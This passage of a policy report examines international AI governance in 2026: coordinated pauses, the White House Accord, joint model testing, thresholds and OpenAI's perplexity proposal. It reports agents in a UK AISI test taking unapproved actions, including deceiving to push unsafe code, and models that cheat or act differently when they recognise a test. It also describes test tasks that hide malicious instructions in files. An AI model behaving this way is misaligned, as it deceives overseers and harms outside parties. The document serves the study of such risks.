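Willison (2026) quotes a proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard under which the leading company would give up less than by stopping entirely. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while giving everyone else access to it. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, argues that the frontier would then stop advancing. That does not quite follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. But the proposal is a fair test of sincerity, since the leading company would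 have to give up an advantage before asking others to do so.

Developers have stopped some work on their own. OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Altman, and locked away the research prototype involved. In early September it still released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes as a major advance. So a short pause does not seem ruinous. The competition argument is much more convincing for a year-long pause, during which customers and researchers might leave for a rival.

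### What competition law allows

Developers that agreed to delay their next models could look like a cartel under US antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors that agree to limit output. Good intentions may not protect the developers. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that such competition endangered public safety.

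*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability pauses and tells its competitors, which then pause related work. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It also identifies antitrust law as an obstacle to pausing jointly.

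The antitrust problem became more pressing in 2026. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, signed "Pacing the Frontier" but warned in a comment, which thezvi reproduces, that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state AI laws, urged developers to coordinate their pace. Public calls for a slowdown probably carry little legal risk by themselves, and less than private talks about release dates. A plaintiff would have to show an actual agreement, and similar public statements rarely prove one.

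American law protects competitors that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would restrict competition. This makes "Pacing the Frontier" legally safer than a private agreement, and may be one reason developers keep appealing to the US government.

Even if Washington exempted safety agreements from antitrust law, competition authorities in Britain, Japan and South Korea could still act against foreign agreements that affect their own markets. They could block a pause, but they could also make one easier by publishing what they would allow. Britain's authority published such guidance for environmental agreements between competitors in 2023.

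### Auditors and one government: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, though federal legislation might follow.

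It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government task force that oversees it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by 31 December each company must set up a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies are therefore choosing their auditors before anyone has finished the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

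The Accord could still grow into something stronger. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation. Such a body writes rules for its own members and disciplines them under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one, and Clayton used to chair the commission that supervises it. It can enforce its rules because a broker it expels can lose the right to trade. An AI version would need a similar sanction, which Congress would probably have to provide.

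OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the American Accord and the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the Accord. Developers that signed the Paris Call made promises to several governments and agreed to publish some of their findings, while under the Accord they answer to a single government and to auditors they hire themselves. People in Japan or Brazil may benefit if the audits lead to safer models, but their governments have no evident right to see the results.

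Even Americans have had trouble finding out what their government is doing. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish a separate, confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. Foreign officials outside a small circle of allies are unlikely to learn more than these groups did.

### Should other governments rely on these norms?

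Developers know their models best, which is one reason to let them lead. They watch a model during training and can run tests that outsiders cannot. But their knowledge has gaps. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

Developers can also act quickly. By early September, OpenAI had begun requiring an alignment test before GPT-6 Astra could be used more widely inside the company. Brazil's AI bill, by comparison, has been in Congress for more than three years. And a developer's policy can apply everywhere at once. A safeguard built into a model protects users in Kenya, where the AI bill is still a draft, as much as users in California.

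Self-interest is the main reason for doubt. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near a trillion dollars, only days before its June statement. A company about to sell shares has good reason to look responsible, though the timing doesn't show that the statement was insincere. Companies also judge their own compliance. Nolan reports that several outside experts believe the Hugging Face breach may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether the breach crossed that threshold.

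Norms written by today's leaders may also help them stay ahead. A joint pause would tend to preserve the current ranking, and testing rules cost a newcomer more, relative to its income, than they cost Google. Lehane's answer is to apply strict rules only to the few richest laboratories. This would help start-ups while they remained small, but if Cohere or Mistral caught up, it would come under rules that its largest competitors had helped to write.

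Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer, but that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards be enforceable. It warns that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of differing national rules but give only an appearance of accountability. Brookings receives money from Google and Meta, though its advice is probably not what they would have wanted.

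One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that do not comply. The task force shows that standards can be enforced without a treaty. The precedent is less encouraging for countries outside the G7, many of which had to follow rules they had no part in drafting. Enforcement would make developers take AI standards more seriously, but countries such as Kenya or Chile would gain a say only if the founders gave them seats.

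Developers cannot solve this problem for other states. At Évian, Altman told the leaders that OpenAI respected their countries' sovereignty, but that it was an American company and American law would govern it.

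## Can several countries test frontier models together?

A government needs people who can test AI models if it does not want to rely on developers' accounts of them. Nine countries and the EU now have evaluation bodies that work together through the International Network, and these bodies published three joint tests between 2024 and 2025. The tests revealed little about which models are dangerous, but they provide the best available evidence on how far one country can trust another's results.

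### How an evaluation body tests a model

To test frontier models together, countries first need access to them. Anyone can download an open-weight model or pay to use a commercial one, but testing a model before its release, or with its safeguards off, requires the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has this kind of access and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Japan's institute has less access. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) lists the main areas of cooperation as sharing information, developing tests and discussing trends, none of which gives the institute a right to examine a particular model.

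The International Network, whose full name is abbreviated to NAAIMES, explains the later steps in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside testers. Testers first write down what they want to measure and why, because comparing two models requires different tasks from judging whether one could help a hacker. They then choose tasks, usually from public benchmarks. A benchmark is of little use if every strong model gets nearly full marks or if its answers were in the training data.

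The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out as much of a model's ability as the question requires. Testers reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, and see whether it does better. In doing so, they risk fitting their method to the test. NAAIMES therefore suggests exploring with two to five tasks, using roughly 70 to 80 percent of the rest for adjustments, and keeping the other 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final score.

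A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but testers often use a second AI model to grade longer ones and check a sample of its marks against human judgement. They must also decide how to count repeated attempts. A model that solves a task once in ten tries scores 100 percent if any success counts, and 10 percent if they take the average. Before reporting a score with its margin of error, testers should read the transcripts, because models sometimes cheat by looking up the answers or behave differently when they recognise a test.

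So far, the members have agreed on how to run the simplest kind of test. The guide covers only automated tests that use existing tasks. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. A government worried about AI helping people build weapons, or about losing control of AI, would need most of these.

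### Staff, money and computing power

Britain's institute, UK AISI, is by far the largest outside the United States, the EU and China. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing power. In September 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office put UK AISI's total staff at over 200.

Japan's AI safety institute had 31 staff in April 2026, including some on loan from other agencies. Japan's Cabinet Office admits in a document that the institute cannot build its own testing tools or carry out evaluations, and that it has mostly written guides for businesses. The government has now given the institute an extra 8.8 billion yen, about £44 million at the exchange rate the document uses, and plans to expand it to 60 staff within a year and 100 within three. The prime minister wants 200, to match Britain. Money is no longer the main constraint, since the grant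 is worth two-thirds of the annual budget of Britain's institute. Hiring may take longer, which is presumably why the ruling party wants to let the institute pay more than civil-service salaries.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, less than a tenth of what Britain spends annually. South Korea's is part of a state electronics research institute, and Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University. Singapore has had more influence than its size would suggest, partly because it offers other countries free testing software called Moonshot. Kenya has a permanent team with a mandate of several years but no dedicated computing power on the public record, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

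### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The United States led the creation of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. India, Brazil and Norway are not members. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members confirmed a new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It still held that role in July 2026, when the Japanese institute described the Network's structure (J-AISI, 2026).

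The two largest members had already renamed their own institutes and shifted their focus. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on competitiveness and national security. The United States probably found it easier to stay in a network for the science of measurement than in one for safety.

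The United States' continued membership in the Network has mattered, even though it took no part in the third joint test. That test used a US government version of one cybersecurity benchmark, and the Network's guide builds on a draft from the US standards agency NIST. But keeping the United States in has narrowed the Network's purpose. Members now mainly discuss how to measure a model, and much less what a government should do about the result.

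The Network has mostly published documents in 2026. In February it published a post, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes three essays by individual institutes. Singapore wrote about testing whole products as well as the models inside them, and France about what to test first when time and computing power are short. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible about methods while holding back dangerous material, such as test questions on weapons. Agents are the next priority. But Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no joint test published since July 2025.

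### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a pilot in November 2024. They ran one model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to compare methods, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The early exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

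The second, in February 2025, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, including the EU. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. One model gave acceptable answers 85 percent of the time on average and the other 74 percent. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result.

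Some results were weaker than that fairly reassuring average. On jailbreaking, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language. Translation also caused problems. Canada's annotators, who handled Cantonese, noticed that one prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

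The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents and again had nine participants. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the part led by Singapore, two models carried out 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks asked directly for help with fraud. Others made a harmless request but hid a malicious instruction in a file, or made it easy to leak private information by accident.

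The agents passed far less often than the chat models had. One averaged about 46 percent and the other 23 percent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents failed about 30 percent of harmless tasks because of execution errors.

Britain led the cybersecurity part. The British, Australian and EU testers gave two open-weight models puzzles in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. They then changed settings one at a time, including the limit on how much text a model could process and the "temperature", which controls how random its output is.

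| What changed | Test | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Chat, 2025 | Within about 10 to 15 percent of English overall |
| Language | Agents, 2025 | Pass rates of 33 to 57 percent for one model, 14 to 35 percent for the other |
| Human or AI grader | Chat, 2025 | Disagreement on up to 18.9 percent of answers, in Japanese |
| Human or AI grader | Agents, 2025 | Disagreement on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on grader and language |
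| Wording of instructions | Cybersecurity, 2025 | Up to about 6 points lower on the easier benchmark; no significant effect overall |
| Temperature | Cybersecurity, 2025 | One model scored 39 percent lower at the highest setting than at the lowest; the other barely changed |
| Text limit doubled | Cybersecurity, 2025 | Almost no extra successes |
| Choice of benchmark | Cybersecurity, 2025 | Success rates of 57 to 68 percent on one, 8 to 11 percent on the other |

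The choice of benchmark mattered most in the cybersecurity test. A government told that a model "solves two-thirds of hacking tasks" would be misled unless it knew which tasks.

The AI graders are more worrying, because testers increasingly rely on them. They were usually too lenient. In the chat test, they often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the agent test, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Their grades differed from humans' most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

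Some of the failures were caused by faults in the tests rather than by the models. One puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. They also found signs of technical faults in the records of 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's.

All three tests were small. The results in both language tests came mostly from a single run, with few annotators per language. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were not frontier models, and the methods may work differently on models that are.

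### When should a country accept another's result?

A model's success in a test is stronger evidence of what it can do than its failure. If British testers show that a model can break into a realistic network, Japan has little reason to repeat the work. If they report that it failed, the cause might be a misnamed file, a poor choice of temperature or too few attempts, rather than a lack of ability. For about half the puzzles on the easier benchmark, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A government can therefore accept an alarming result from abroad fairly readily, but it should ask for the records before accepting a reassuring one.

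Whether one country can rely on another's results also depends on the type of test. A program can check whether an agent found the hidden string, and the result will be the same in Nairobi as in London. But whether a reply to a question about copyright or medical records is acceptable depends on local law, language and custom. Kenya could reasonably rely on Britain's tests of hacking ability and still need its own tests of whether safeguards work in Kiswahili. In the 2025 chat test, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions.

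Officials can use another country's test result only if they know the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the settings, the number of attempts and how closely the grader's scores matched those given by people. The Paris Call's promise to publish findings in a standard format would help if the format included all this. Ideally, the receiving country would also rerun a sample of the tasks.

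Adan and colleagues reviewed each institute's documented role in the three tests and found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles, though Canada's presence suggests that national wealth isn't the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. That would cost more and probably slow the tests, but an institute that has only translated and graded will find it hard to spot a mistake in another institute's set-up.

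### The British incident of July 2026

UK AISI discovered the nineteen unapproved actions that agents took during its July 2026 testing after security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on the 28th. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the actions to ten of the 122 runs in a routine test of hacking ability. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get unsafe code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute stopped the test within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

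The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the incident is poor evidence of how these models behave in ordinary use. In some runs, faulty instructions had also indicated that the agent had no permitted way to finish its task. A similar fault a year earlier had only lowered a model's test score. But agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were adequate. UK AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real.

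This is a strong argument for sharing incident reports between countries. The institute describes its settings as common practice in testing, so other laboratories may have been running the same risk without knowing it. The people an agent contacts could live in any country. A small team in Nairobi or Seoul could also copy the precautions the institute is now adopting, such as monitoring agents as they work and making testers justify internet access, before it has an accident.

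Existing rules would probably not cover such a case, because South Korea's draft notice and California's law require companies to report, and here a government laboratory was running two companies' models. The British institute published its findings and told those affected, but the Network's published work in 2026 is about methods and creates no channel for urgent warnings. Japan wants to use the Network to learn of foreign incidents that normal reporting lines miss. Chatham House would go further and have it support cross-border rapid-response teams, though the Network was not designed for political action. Incident reports seem the easier place to start, because members could agree on a one-page form without first agreeing on how to score a model.

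### Britain, Canada and the shared evidence base

On 13 October 2026 two members, Britain and Canada, renewed a bilateral partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, share more information about frontier risks, and hold regular exchanges on capabilities and testing methods.

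Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations would make the most difference, but they are also the least certain parts of the agreement, because Canada and Britain will only be "exploring" them. For Canada, which has no documented model run in the joint tests, sending people to work alongside British testers could be more useful than sharing documents. The agreement also sends sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. This gives the two countries an existing secure channel, but it leaves out Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya.

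Countries with no testers can still draw on common summaries of the science. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations have nominated members of its advisory panel. The second edition, published in February 2026, reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The report deliberately avoids recommending policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to cite it. They may also cite the work of the UN's new scientific panel. But a yearly review soon falls behind the models, and governments can't use it to judge whether a newly released model is safe.

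In the Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, about 100 researchers from eleven countries, including the United States and China, agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them after release. They argued that even rivals benefit from sharing some of this work, much as competing aircraft makers do from sharing safety information. The Consensus does not bind any government or company, but it is valuable because Chinese researchers helped write it, whereas no Chinese institute belongs to the Network.

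### Is measuring enough?

Schwab and colleagues found that testers outside the EU have no power to act on their results, which is the obvious objection to joint testing. If a developer disliked a British finding, it could release the model anyway and decline to submit the next one. Testing one model also would not reveal that a company was secretly training another. Detecting that would require inspections of data centres.

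Defenders of the Network reply that common measurement has to come first, and the joint tests support this. AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of agent tasks. If ten countries banned any model that helped with fraud in more than a fifth of test cases, the same model could be legal in Singapore and illegal in Kenya because their graders differed. A developer would have good grounds to challenge such a rule in court.

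However, the argument applies only to rules that depend on a score. It doesn't apply to duties to report accidents or to show a model to an evaluation body before release. Governments that put off these duties until the science is settled could wait a long time. The Network took twenty months to produce its first guide, which doesn't cover agents. By the end of the month the guide came out, agents were contacting strangers from inside a British government test.

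Japan is planning to link model testing to government action. Under the Cabinet Office's draft, its institute would give technical support to government investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act and help officials write guidelines and binding rules. The institute would first have to learn to run the tests. The Act has no penalties, so a bad result would lead at most to official pressure.

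## Why is it so hard to agree on a safety threshold?

A test result can trigger a duty only if someone has decided beforehand which results are unacceptable. Governments began working on this in Seoul in May 2024, at the same summit where companies made their safety commitments. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Kenya signed, but Brazil and Norway did not. China attended but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

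The ministers described two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not list cyberattacks, which caused much of the alarm about AI in 2026. The weapons clause covered only non-state actors, so it left out what governments might do with the same models.

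Ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but assigned nobody to write them. The Paris summit produced no common threshold. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a general statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and the United Kingdom complained that the text did too little on national security. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on access and development and also ended without a threshold.

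### Counting operations

A compute threshold is the simplest kind to write down. Engineers estimate the operations used in training with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

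For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the EU presumes that the model carries systemic risk. It is about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶, so California does not classify the model as a frontier model. South Korea uses California's number and adds two further conditions.

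This method is attractive because a developer knows before training starts whether its model will cross the threshold, and nobody has to run a dangerous experiment to find out. It also spares universities and small firms. Performing ten septillion operations is not harmful in itself, so the number works best as a rough filter for models that deserve a closer look. The EU uses it in roughly this way. The European Commission can change the number or include a model below it, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose the risk.

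Even the count of training operations is open to dispute. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it. The lower figure is correct because unused parameters add no operations, but an official who knew only the model's total size would overestimate the count by a factor of eighteen.

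Deciding which work belongs in the total is harder. A developer may abandon some training attempts, repeat calculations to save memory, or do much of its work outside the main run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving this work out would let developers keep large parts of the process from regulators.

### Why a fixed number goes stale

Developers keep getting more capability from each computing operation. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a writer's note about Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic had contacted the writer to say that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

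Training runs did not grow as much as outsiders thought. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Some of the best American models apparently fall below 10²⁶, the number at which California's and South Korea's rules for frontier models start. This is awkward for both governments, and it revives the old complaint that the Korean threshold would leave the law with little to regulate. It also makes 10²⁶ a doubtful test of which countries host a frontier developer, though Schwab and colleagues use it to classify France and Canada as middle powers.

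Suppose the operations needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds every year. In a little over two years, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵, and a model with it could fall below the EU's threshold too.

Reasoning at run time adds ability that the formula leaves out. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems if it can write more of them. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. A user can have the model reason for longer well after a regulator has classified it. The extra reasoning is also getting cheaper. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about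 40-fold a year.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, causes a different problem. The small model benefits from the large one's training, but its own total leaves out those operations. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several open-weight models this way, using about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. It reported that a version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. A law could add the large model's operations to the small one's total, but a regulator may not know which large model the developer used, especially if it belonged to a competitor.

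Regulators cannot solve these problems by only raising or only lowering the compute threshold. As training becomes more efficient, they have reason to lower it so that it still covers capable models, but as chips get cheaper, they also have reason to raise it so that it doesn't cover more and more ordinary ones. Some draft treaties would cap training compute anyway, mainly because inspectors can look for large numbers of chips.

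### Thresholds for what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids this by applying to the finished model's abilities, however the developer produced them. The usual example is whether a model could help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. If 10 percent succeeded without the model and 25 percent with it, the model would have added 15 percentage points, and somebody would still have to decide whether that is too many.

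The leading developers have each answered that question in words. The 2025 versions of their safety frameworks set the following thresholds for biological weapons.

| Developer | What triggers the threshold | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | The model gives novices "meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, so that they can create a known biological or chemical threat | Reduce the risk sufficiently before release and tighten security |
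| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model can "significantly" help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Apply its third level of protection against misuse and theft |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a "severe" scale | Protect the model from theft and, before release, make a documented case that the risk is acceptable |

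These similar thresholds could classify the same model differently. A model that helped a novice to make a toxin but not to spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage, so its testers also need to estimate how many people would attempt one. None of the companies says in numbers how much help is "meaningful", "significant" or "severe".

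In all three cases, the response is to add protections. OpenAI reserves a halt for a higher level, which it calls "critical". In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic applied their stronger protections to new models without having shown that the models had crossed the threshold, because they couldn't rule it out.

### Astra and the burden of proof

In August 2026 OpenAI had the same doubt about the higher level, "critical". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework defined it, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

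Ruling that out is very hard. Suppose testers have a model attack a well-defended practice network 60 times, and it fails every time. By a statistical rule of thumb, they can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is no higher than about 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 5 percent here. But if the rate were 5 percent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 99 percent chance of getting in at least once.

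The testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to lower the limit to 0.1 percent. The result would still hold only for that network and those settings, and the international joint tests found that settings can change scores considerably. It would also assume that the model showed its full ability in the tests.

Testers can make two errors. A false alarm delays a harmless model, and the developer loses sales. A missed danger puts a harmful model on the market, and the victim may be a bank or hospital in another country. With the same evidence, a stricter rule reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms. An agreement therefore has to settle whether developers or regulators have the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, a model is delayed if developers must show that it is below the threshold, and released if regulators must show that it is above.

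OpenAI made the more cautious choice by putting the burden of proof on itself, but it also judged the evidence, and it released the model in early September. It told Axios that it was also rewriting the framework because most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a fair reason, but other governments can hardly rely on a threshold that the company revises just as one of its models may be reaching it.

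A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had concluded that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI was worried about what Astra could do, while Anthropic considered what its models could do with safeguards in place. Both are reasonable to measure, and an agreement would have to say which one the threshold uses. If the threshold takes safeguards into account, somebody has to test those too, and a thief who steals the model may be able to remove them.

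Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised OpenAI's pause and argued that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. This seems better than a fixed delay, but it leaves open what a reasonable standard is and who decides when a developer has met it.

Outside experts can help only if they can publish what they find. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the research group METR unusual access to evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. To avoid helping other developers, the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

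Even with access, METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. In a separate report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late November, OpenAI suggested a measure that needs no simulated attacks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed limits based on perplexity.

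Suppose a model predicts a three-word text one word at a time and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5, and a perfect one would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower is better for both.

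One clear advantage of using perplexity instead of counting operations is that it measures the result of training, so developers aren't exempted for training more efficiently. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) prefers it to compute for that reason.

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Later limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

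Pachocki also published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A developer would take more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below the current level at the old rate, but only about four months at the new one. The acceleration is less certain than it looks from these figures, because OpenAI's sample was small. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may explain the pattern, though thezvi doubts it.

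### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

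OpenAI's own models show how much this leaves out. Faisal reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

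A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability rather than its maximum.

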